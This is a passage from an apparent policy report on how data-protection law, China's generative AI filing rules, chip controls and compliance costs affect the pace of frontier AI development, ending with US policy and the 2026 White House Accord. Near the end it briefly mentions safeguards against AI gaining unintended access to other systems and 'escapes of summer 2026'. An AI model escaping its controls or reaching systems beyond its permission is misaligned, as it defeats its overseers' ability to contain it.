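The block was sudden and affected only one country, which made it a useful quasi-experiment. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the activity of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In their first paper, in 2023, they studied more than 8,000 users and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Search and network data indicated that more Italians were using tools to get around the block.

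Their 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered more than 36,000 programmers and reached a different conclusion. Less experienced Italian programmers wrote more and better code for a short time after Italy blocked ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the block did. Any programmers who got around the block would also make its measured effect smaller than the effect of actually losing ChatGPT.

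The block had little effect on the internal frontier, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4 two weeks earlier and its staff could keep using it. A rule that stopped the researchers who build AI from using it would affect the frontier more, especially now that AI does much more of their work than it could in 2023.

### Whether the findings apply to frontier developers

Data protection law already seems to explain most late AI releases in Europe, and it could affect training too. In the cloud study, data and computation were strong complements, so firms that used less data also bought less computation. If the same is true of training, a rule on data could make large training runs less worthwhile even if it didn't limit their size. A shift away from entirely new products, like the one in Germany, would also be worrying in AI, which depends on new ideas.

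Compliance can also take up a great deal of research time. One Scandinavian medical consortium reported spending more time on GDPR compliance over three years than on research. If a frontier developer lost half its research time this way, the square-root rule from the first section implies that algorithmic progress would slow by about 29% for as long as the burden lasted. But one consortium's anecdote is weak evidence about the large AI companies, which can hire lawyers to do much of this work. Health data also has special legal protection, and public institutions tend to be very cautious about it.

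The case against applying the findings is stronger. Nearly all the leading developers are American, and the studies of cloud use and venture capital treat American firms as the unaffected comparison group. If European firms fall behind American ones, Europe loses, but the frontier hasn't necessarily slowed. If investors responded to the GDPR by moving money to American start-ups, the law may even have helped the frontier slightly. American developers must follow the GDPR when they serve Europeans, but they can withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did, and continue their research.

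The GDPR's effects also depended on firm size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the burden on small firms as the robust finding in this literature, and the overall costs as modest. In the cloud study, data costs rose half as much for the largest firms as for the smallest. Google and Facebook, whose parent companies both build frontier models, gained market share at first. A small European company might abandon an AI project because of compliance costs that a frontier developer would hardly notice.

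By a rough calculation, the measured costs would matter little at the frontier. Suppose a developer's costs rose by 0.62%, the figure for software firms, and it cut its computing power by the same proportion. With computing power growing fourfold a year, the developer would fall less than two days behind. If it instead cut computation by 15%, the reduction found among European cloud customers, it would fall about six weeks behind.

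Either lag would be a one-off delay if the developer's computing power then grew as fast as before. In the cloud study, the gap between European and American firms widened for two years but began to level off in late 2020 and early 2021. The later figures suggest that the GDPR lowered the level of computation without permanently lowering its growth rate, though the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law make them less reliable.

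## China's generative AI rules and the pace of its labs

The GDPR's effect on the frontier is hard to see because nearly all the leading developers are American. China is a better test in one respect, because several Chinese companies build models close to the frontier. Since 2023 they have needed official clearance before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, which no European or American law requires.

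### What the Interim Measures require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt, so a lab can train a model of any size and use it for its own research without the Measures applying. China's exemption depends on who can use the system, unlike the EU's research exemption, which depends on the purpose of the work.

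A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must train on lawfully obtained data and have a legal basis for using personal information. The service's output must respect "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite people to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly any general chatbot, also needs a security assessment and a filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" system in which the company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. An app that uses somebody else's filed model through an API needs only a local registration, according to Digital Policy Alert.

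China's cybersecurity standards committee published pass marks for the assessment in February 2024. They cover 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and copyright. The main tests are:

- **Training data:** people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Output:** the model answers at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
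- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer.

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Running a few thousand questions takes little computing power, though people have to write the questions and judge the answers. A company can also meet much of the standard by adding filters, which don't change the model itself. Removing banned political material from the training data probably does little harm to the model's coding or mathematics skills, which count for most in many capability scores.

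The draft that the CAC published in April 2023 would have affected development much more.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Systems not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
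| After a model produces banned content | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by further training | Correct the problem, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |

No developer can guarantee that trillions of words are true. The three-month deadline would also have diverted researchers and computing power from the next model whenever users found a new kind of banned answer. The final version removed or weakened the clauses most likely to slow progress but kept the check before release.

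### Filing times and Ernie Bot

Companies had filed 64 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to the regulator's figures in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). They completed another 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The total reached 796 by 28 February 2026. The list includes the leading labs' products, such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025).

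Beijing officials reported in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time in the city to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). This official figure covers only one city and may leave out companies that are still waiting or gave up, but it gives a rough idea of the delay. As with the American reviews, the delay stays fixed if the lab builds its next model while it waits, and nothing in the Measures prevents that.

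Early applicants waited longer. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and let invited users and business customers test it. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later and 16 days after the Measures took effect. Part of that wait may have been technical, since Baidu was still improving the product. But Baichuan and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also opened their chatbots on 31 August. All three are unlikely to have become ready on the same day, so by the end they were probably waiting for official clearance.

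The wait did not stop Baidu from developing new models. It announced Ernie 3.5 in June, before the public had access, and Ernie 4.0 in October, about seven weeks after the public launch, so much of the work on Ernie 4.0 must have been done before the launch. Baidu did lose five months of ordinary users' questions and complaints, which might have helped it improve later versions, but nobody can tell from the dates how much that mattered. Most of the wait also came before the Measures applied, when companies did not know what the final rules would be, so the 168 days are a poor estimate of how long a filing delays a public launch today.

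### The lag behind American models

If the Measures slowed Chinese labs relative to American ones, the Chinese labs' lag should have grown after August 2023. A 20% slowdown in Chinese progress, with nothing to offset it, would add 2.4 months to the lag each year, or about eight months by December 2026.

Hardly any record from before the Measures exists for comparison. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Ernie Bot came out later, less than five months before the Measures took effect. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. American companies made every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that time.

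The lag seems to have shrunk for the first year and a half. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5 on a SemiAnalysis composite of four benchmarks. DeepSeek released R1 the following month, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 130 days behind the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. Comparisons of open-weight and closed models cover most of the leading Chinese labs, because those labs usually publish their models' weights.

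The gap widened in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in July, about 2 points below the American record. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out between September and December and scored no higher, while the American record rose to 154, widening the gap to nearly 9 points. These scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, which isn't enough to explain the change. The Measures don't explain it well either, since they had already been in effect for two years and companies were completing filings faster than before.

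The lag narrowed again in 2026. Raschka puts it at 95 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, and 64 days when it released those of the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stanford's AI Index similarly found that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had largely closed (Caixin Global, 2026). The lag has therefore both grown and shrunk under the same rules, and it has not grown by anything close to eight months.

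Current estimates still range from about three months to seven.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, general capability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
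| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The last two rows come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI. The subject tested probably explains most of the difference, because Epoch finds a lag of only four months on general capability. AISI's figure for cybersecurity had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so Chinese labs appear to be catching up in cybersecurity too, though from further behind.

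The measured lag also depends on the choice of model and dates. Epoch published its cybersecurity result on 16 October, 19 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Moonshot offered the model through its API on 23 October (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights on 4 November. The lag is 52 days to the API release, 64 to the weights, and 93 to 3 December, when Raschka calculated it. All three figures are correct, but switching between them could create a false trend.

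Popular public benchmarks may also overstate how capable Chinese models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private data. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Trailing the frontier by a few months is not by itself evidence of heavy regulation. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Amazon did not need Chinese clearance to release it.

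### Chips, copying and subsidies

The Measures were one of several things affecting Chinese labs. The United States imposed chip controls on 7 October 2022, ten months before the Measures took effect. Allen told a US House committee in *Written Testimony* that Nvidia then designed the H800, a weaker version of its H100 chip, to comply with the controls. In October 2023 the United States restricted the H800 as well. A before-and-after study of the Measures would therefore include a second, probably stronger shock to Chinese labs, two months after the Measures took effect.

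Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's measured lag is much shorter than the roughly 17 months that this sevenfold gap would imply if capability depended only on computing power and computing power grew fourfold a year. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, which the national figures exclude, and they use what they have more efficiently. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's training compute. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for a training run on H800s suggests similar efficiency, though Allen stresses that it excludes the hundreds of experiments that came before.

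Chinese labs may also have kept up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. CTV News reports that US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied this and credited original changes to the model's architecture, according to CTech. A Chinese response translated by CSET claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too. CTV News also reports that the Commerce Department was investigating whether companies like Moonshot had obtained American chips illegally.

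To the extent that the accusation is true, the lag is a poor measure of how Chinese regulation affects progress. A lab that copies the leader can stay a few months behind even if domestic rules have badly slowed its original research, and it can fall further behind when the leader blocks the copying, even if no law has changed. The second situation may have occurred in the late summer of 2026. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes more than two months without a new Chinese flagship model after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the lull in October, and 佘 takes the model as evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on copying. The two-month gap is weak evidence either way, since Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases.

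Government support helps AI companies move faster, which could hide a slowdown caused by the filing system. In 2026, for example, Shanghai offered companies vouchers towards renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data (上海市经济信息化委 (2026)).

### Limits on compute

A new American rule may make the effect of compute easier to see. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences aimed at restricting Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Chinese labs had been able to rent such chips without importing them.

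Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the sources blamed part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

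These are anonymous accounts of what companies expect, and the rule had been in force for only a week. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, whereas some data centres may get licences. Labs could also turn to Chinese chips or build smaller models. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, released on 23 November with 750 billion parameters, match models about three or four times as large. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which is longer than most current estimates but within the range since 2023.

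Even so, the contrast with the Interim Measures is large. A lab that finishes a new generation every six months would complete its fourth in month 24. If filing took two months for each model, the public in China would get the fourth in month 26. If generations were instead a year apart, the lab itself would not have the fourth until month 48. Progress would then be half as fast both inside and outside the lab, assuming each generation brought the same improvement.

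Chip controls are the clearest example of regulation that could slow AI development. But they are American rules that slow Chinese labs, which are behind the frontier, and they might not slow the leading labs at all. Data centres in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times. If American developers rent that capacity, the controls could slightly speed up progress at the frontier while slowing China's labs. A later section discusses proposals for a similar limit on the leading American labs, which would have a different effect.

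China may add its own restrictions. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs, so labs could keep most of their foreign customers. It would not limit training in China. The main risk to the labs' pace is that they might need Chinese permission to put a restricted model in an overseas data centre, as well as the American licence for the chips there.

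## Compliance costs and the position of the leading labs

Chip controls restrict hardware that labs need for training. Most European and American laws on frontier models instead require labs to spend money and staff time on compliance, so their effect on progress depends on how large those costs are and who pays them. The largest published estimates of compliance costs are a poor guide to this effect because most of them cover rules on AI applications, not frontier models.

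### What the high-risk rules cost

The AI Act's "high-risk" rules apply to uses such as assessing students. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that these rules would cost €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed Act.

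Both numbers came from research that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did for the European Commission, and CEPS objected to how Mueller used it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the estimate of 17% in extra costs was for high-risk systems at companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller seems to have applied the 17% to all AI spending, although CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. The €400,000 is probably the cost of setting up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for checking its products) and maintaining it for a year. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it was misleading to include this cost because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system.

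A tenth of Mueller's total is about €620 million a year, close to the top of the official range. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives a maximum of €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, or €200–600 million in total. It adds €68–204 million if technical standards aren't ready, based on a survey in which companies expected costs to rise by 34% on average. That average seems to include the 40% of companies that gave no figure, counted as zero. Without them, it would be about 57%.

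Industry figures are much higher. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, estimates that the Act could cost companies about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. But that law mainly concerns algorithmic discrimination, so even an accurate projection would be of little use for estimating the cost of training a frontier model.

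### What the frontier rules cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with the strictest rules then being negotiated for general-purpose models. It assumes that each model needs five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, plus outside evaluations, documentation and a quality management system. The total is about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26.

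The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had an interest in showing that they would be cheap. It presents the cost of compliance as 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model, but that investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. For a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the cost is nearly €1 million, which is 0.42% of the investment but would be 3% or 4% of the roughly $30 million cost of the training run alone. The estimate also leaves out protecting the model from theft, which the final Act requires and which could cost more than everything else combined.

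American estimates are rougher. The Commerce Department under President Biden proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from frontier developers, and estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) notes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that three trade groups called this far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company, which doesn't build frontier models, suggested the rule would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

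The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), mostly covers the state's own spending and gives no figure for developers' costs. It reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year, including funding for eight staff, to carry out an earlier version of the bill.

The most specific estimate of the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act comes from a critic. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. This method is weak, and the version they read was stricter than the final law. But even 2,810 hours at $500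 an hour would cost only about $1.4 million.

### A large lab and a small one

Suppose a law requires 20 full-time staff, at $400,000 each, and two outside audits a year, at $1 million each. The total of $10 million is about seven times the highest estimates above, to allow for what they leave out. The leading lab is the illustrative company from earlier sections, which spends $30 billion a year on computing. The small developer spends $50 million. Both pay for compliance by cutting their computing budgets, and computing power otherwise grows fourfold a year, so

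lag in years = −ln(1 − share of budget lost) / ln 4

| Annual cost of the duty | Leading lab | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 million | 0.005% of budget, less than an hour behind | 2.8% of budget, 7 days behind |
| $10 million | 0.03%, 2 hours | 20%, 59 days |
| $25 million | 0.08%, 5 hours | 50%, 6 months |
| $1.5 billion | 5%, 2 weeks | 30 times its budget |

If losing 5% of the computing budget is enough to matter, the duty matters to the small developer once it costs $2.5 million a year, and to the leading lab once it costs $1.5 billion a year. The lag this loss causes for each developer stays fixed as long as both budgets keep growing as before.

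Diverting researchers to compliance could hurt a lab more than the expense. If the 20 staff came from a research team of 2,000, the square-root rule implies that algorithmic progress would be 0.5% slower for as long as the duty lasted, compared with about 23% slower for a team of 50. A leading lab can avoid most of this by hiring compliance specialists, but it would lose more from a late release. Based on the earlier estimate for a three-month delay, delaying a release worldwide by one week would cost the lab about $150 million, as much as 15 years of the assumed duty.

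### Whether rules entrench the leaders

Many critics think that safety rules protect the companies already at the frontier. Compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size, so they take up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Large companies also have the staff to influence the rules, which then tend to resemble what those companies already do. Small developers give up or never start, leaving the leaders with fewer rivals.

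The point about fixed costs is well supported by the arithmetic above and by the GDPR's heavier burden on small firms. The Dodd-Frank Act was aimed at Wall Street, but 90% of small American banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The article argues for more AI regulation, so its acknowledgment of these costs carries some weight.

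There is also some truth in the claim about influence. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) observes that SB 53 and RAISE essentially require documents similar to those that frontier companies already produced voluntarily. That suits the existing companies, but it also makes compliance easier for newcomers, who can copy the approach from the published documents. And large companies' trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed SB 53, which would be surprising if those companies had written it to suit themselves.

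The argument's weakest claim is that fewer rivals would follow. SB 53 and RAISE reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a duty costing $10 million would take at most 2% of that revenue. RAISE does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. According to Frazier (2026) in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, start-ups dispute that the revenue cut-offs free them from higher compliance costs. They could be right if, for example, large customers demand the same documents from every supplier. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk depends on compute, not revenue, so it is more likely to affect a small developer.

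Training is a much larger barrier than compliance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that frontier training could require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than any start-up could raise. That may be too pessimistic about start-ups, since Anthropic was founded as one in 2021. But at the same rate as the $30 million run, a run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $300 million, and a developer that can afford that can probably afford another $10 million for compliance.

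Cut-offs can also exempt more than legislators intended. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because they would affect only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that, only months later, DeepSeek apparently spent far less than that on the final training run for the base model behind R1, so SB 1047 might not have covered such a model. Such exemptions are a problem for safety, but they make the rules less likely to entrench the leading labs.

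Developers of open-weight models give their models away, which may keep their revenue below the cut-offs, but they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded or monitor how everyone uses it. A law requiring continued control after release would therefore cost them more than it would cost a company that runs its model on its own servers. Davis Polk says that RAISE's compute threshold counts fine-tuning as well as original training, so some small firms that adapt very large open models might also qualify as frontier developers, though only with the lighter duties.

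Chinese developers may escape American state laws. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), for example, argues that New York has no practical way to enforce the law against a Chinese developer with no US presence. The law could then put small American open-weight developers at a disadvantage, but it wouldn't protect the leading labs from the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese and only a few months behind them.

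The burden on small firms may also shrink as AI does more of the paperwork. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work. These triggers would help with forms and reports, though the paper says that rules can remain costly for other reasons. AI would do little to reduce the burden of a mandatory wait or a ban on releasing a model.

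### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to capture regulators, and blamed it for state laws that he thought were harming start-ups. There is a plausible case for suspicion. Anthropic had published its own risk framework before any law required one, so a mandate would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. It has also endorsed SB 53, and its warnings about AI's dangers strengthen the case for rules. Frazier generally admires the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but advises some scepticism because of Amodei's financial stake.

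Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company. In a later essay, which Frazier discusses, Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to exempt smaller companies unlikely to build frontier models, and cites the $500 million cut-offs in SB 53 and RAISE. Amodei also wants governments to impose no more burden than necessary.

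SB 53 would be a poor tool for shutting out small rivals, though nobody outside Anthropic can be sure of its motives. The law exempts most small rivals from its heaviest duties and binds OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can easily afford to comply. The accusation would be more serious if Anthropic pushed for a law requiring a licence to train models. Incumbents could then help write a standard they already met, and newcomers would have to wait for permission to start. Belfield's proposal to make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance would carry some of this risk. Frazier warns that high compliance costs or vague safety standards could concentrate power further, one of the dangers Amodei says AI poses.

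Abiri makes nearly the opposite accusation, that technology companies use the fear of losing to China to escape regulation. Abiri cites Amodei's argument to Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. A company can favour transparency rules and oppose a pause. Both positions may serve its interests and also be sincere, so it is more useful to ask what each rule would do than to judge the company's motives.

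### What less competition would do to the pace

Even if rules entrenched the leaders, the frontier wouldn't necessarily slow. Economists have long disagreed about whether competition speeds innovation. Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with secure profits could better afford to innovate, while Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from innovating than a competitive firm does, because the new product replaces sales it already has. Both effects could occur in AI. Fewer rivals would mean higher profits to spend on training and less duplicated work, but also less pressure to hurry and fewer independent attempts to find better methods.

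Suppose five equal developers share all the computing power used for frontier AI, and two of them leave. If the other three divide the departing developers' chips equally, each has 67% more computing power, which would put it about four and a half months ahead of where it would have been. But if weaker competition then slowed the growth in their computing power from fourfold to three-and-a-half-fold a year, they would lose the whole gain in a little under four years and fall further behind after that.

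Compliance costs are unlikely to change the pace of frontier progress much. The developers they might drive out are small. If those developers held 2% of the computing power, transferring it to the remaining developers would advance the frontier by only about five days. The loss of their ideas might matter more, because a small lab can discover a method that everyone later uses. The leading labs would continue to compete, since all of them can afford to comply.

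### Whether good rules speed progress

The Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, holds that well-designed environmental standards prompt innovation worth more than the cost of compliance. A company that has to cut pollution might discover a process that also wastes less material. Abiri applies the idea to AI and argues, with evidence from several industries, that good regulation need not sacrifice speed for safety.

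| Evidence that Abiri cites | Reported result | Problem when applied to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| British "sandbox" for testing financial products under supervision | Authorisation 40% faster; 15% more funding | The time saved is relative to slower regulation, not to no regulation |
| US drug approval after reforms | Median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 | Same problem |
| IBM's use of shared data standards | Data clearance 58–62% faster | IBM's own report, and no law required it |
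| Survey of institutional investors | 57% named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth | The survey was about digital assets |
| California's zero-emission vehicle rules | Helped create Tesla | The rules created demand for electric cars |

The environmental evidence is the strongest, but it mostly bears on safety methods rather than capability progress. Abiri cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as showing that regulation consistently drives innovation, but another review in the article's notes finds only that effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can encourage cleaner technologies. By analogy, AI safety rules might produce better safety methods. They would speed up capability progress only if those methods also made models more useful or easier to train. That is possible, but pollution studies can't establish it.

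The drug and finance examples better support Abiri's other claim, that clear rules with fixed deadlines can be faster than unpredictable enforcement. The open-ended hold on Claude Fable 5 is an example of such enforcement. The drug and finance examples do not show whether a light intervention would be faster than none.

Winter and Bullock argue, more modestly, that governments can prepare for dangerous AI without slowing AI progress much. Under their strategy, "radical optionality", a government avoids heavy rules for now but spends freely on its ability to regulate later. It collects reports from developers, protects whistleblowers, tests models and hires experts. Taxpayers bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock describe the burden of the abandoned federal reporting rule as about five companies each sending an email every few months, and say that none of the affected companies objected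 to the basic idea. They consider outside audits somewhat more burdensome but still fairly cheap if well designed.

They don't measure developers' costs, and their description of the reporting rule probably understates the work, since someone has to prepare what goes in the email. Still, even if the true burden were five times the official estimate, it would be about 1,700 hours a year, less than one full-time employee's work. They also acknowledge that conflicting state laws could be expensive and that forcing companies to publish trade secrets would harm innovation. Their claim is therefore credible for the measures they propose now. The long-term effect on progress is harder to predict, because a government with this capacity could also impose strict rules more quickly if it decided they were necessary.

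## Shifts in US policy and the outlook for timelines

US federal policy on frontier AI has changed direction several times since 2023. Most of these shifts changed what companies had to report or how officials talked about AI, and had little direct effect on training, though supporters and critics often describe them as speeding the technology up or slowing it down.

### From the 2023 order to the White House Accord

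| Step | What it required of developers | Connection to training |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports on large models | Covered training, but only through reporting |
| Revocation, January 2025 | Nothing | Ended the reports |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nothing | Sought faster permits for data centres |
| Moratorium on state laws, rejected July 2025 | Nothing | Would have blocked state rules on training |
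| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Nothing | None directly; it targeted the states |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Audits, controls and board reviews, all voluntary | Depends on the controls each company chooses |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to regulating training. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover the training, the protection of the model's weights against theft, and the results of safety tests. Companies didn't need permission to train and didn't have to wait for a reply. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The revocation can't have saved developers much time, since by the official estimate the reports would have taken each company only a few hundred hours a year.

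The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave federal agencies instructions but imposed no duties on developers. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and for quicker permits for data centres and power. The permits could matter more for the pace of progress than the reports did. With computing power growing fourfold a year, a developer that got 10% more through faster construction would be about 25 days ahead. But nobody has shown that the plan had an effect of that size, and companies were already building as fast as they could.

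Congress meanwhile considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding because of concerns that it would otherwise break the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of budget bills (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time. The main bills the moratorium would have blocked, in California, New York and Michigan, were mostly about transparency, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how states had moved away from liability after the controversy over SB 1047.

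Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. According to *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), the order set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state laws in court, told the administration to review those laws, and again threatened states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however. New York enacted the RAISE Act the same month, and SB 53 took effect in California a few weeks later.

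The administration's tone changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. By the end of June, the White House had set up voluntary pre-release reviews and used export controls to hold back two of Anthropic's models. Both measures mainly affected finished models.

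Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Its safeguards include protection against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

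The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published these:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | An outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | A public schedule for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards that the controls must meet |
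| End of January 2027 | If possible, a first compliance review by independent board members |

The auditors have no set date for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company can therefore meet the audit deadline by signing a contract. Only the technical controls are likely to affect training, for example if a company isolated its training environments from the internet. But each company sets its own internal standards, and after the escapes of summer 2026 some would probably have tightened security anyway.

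### The fight over state laws

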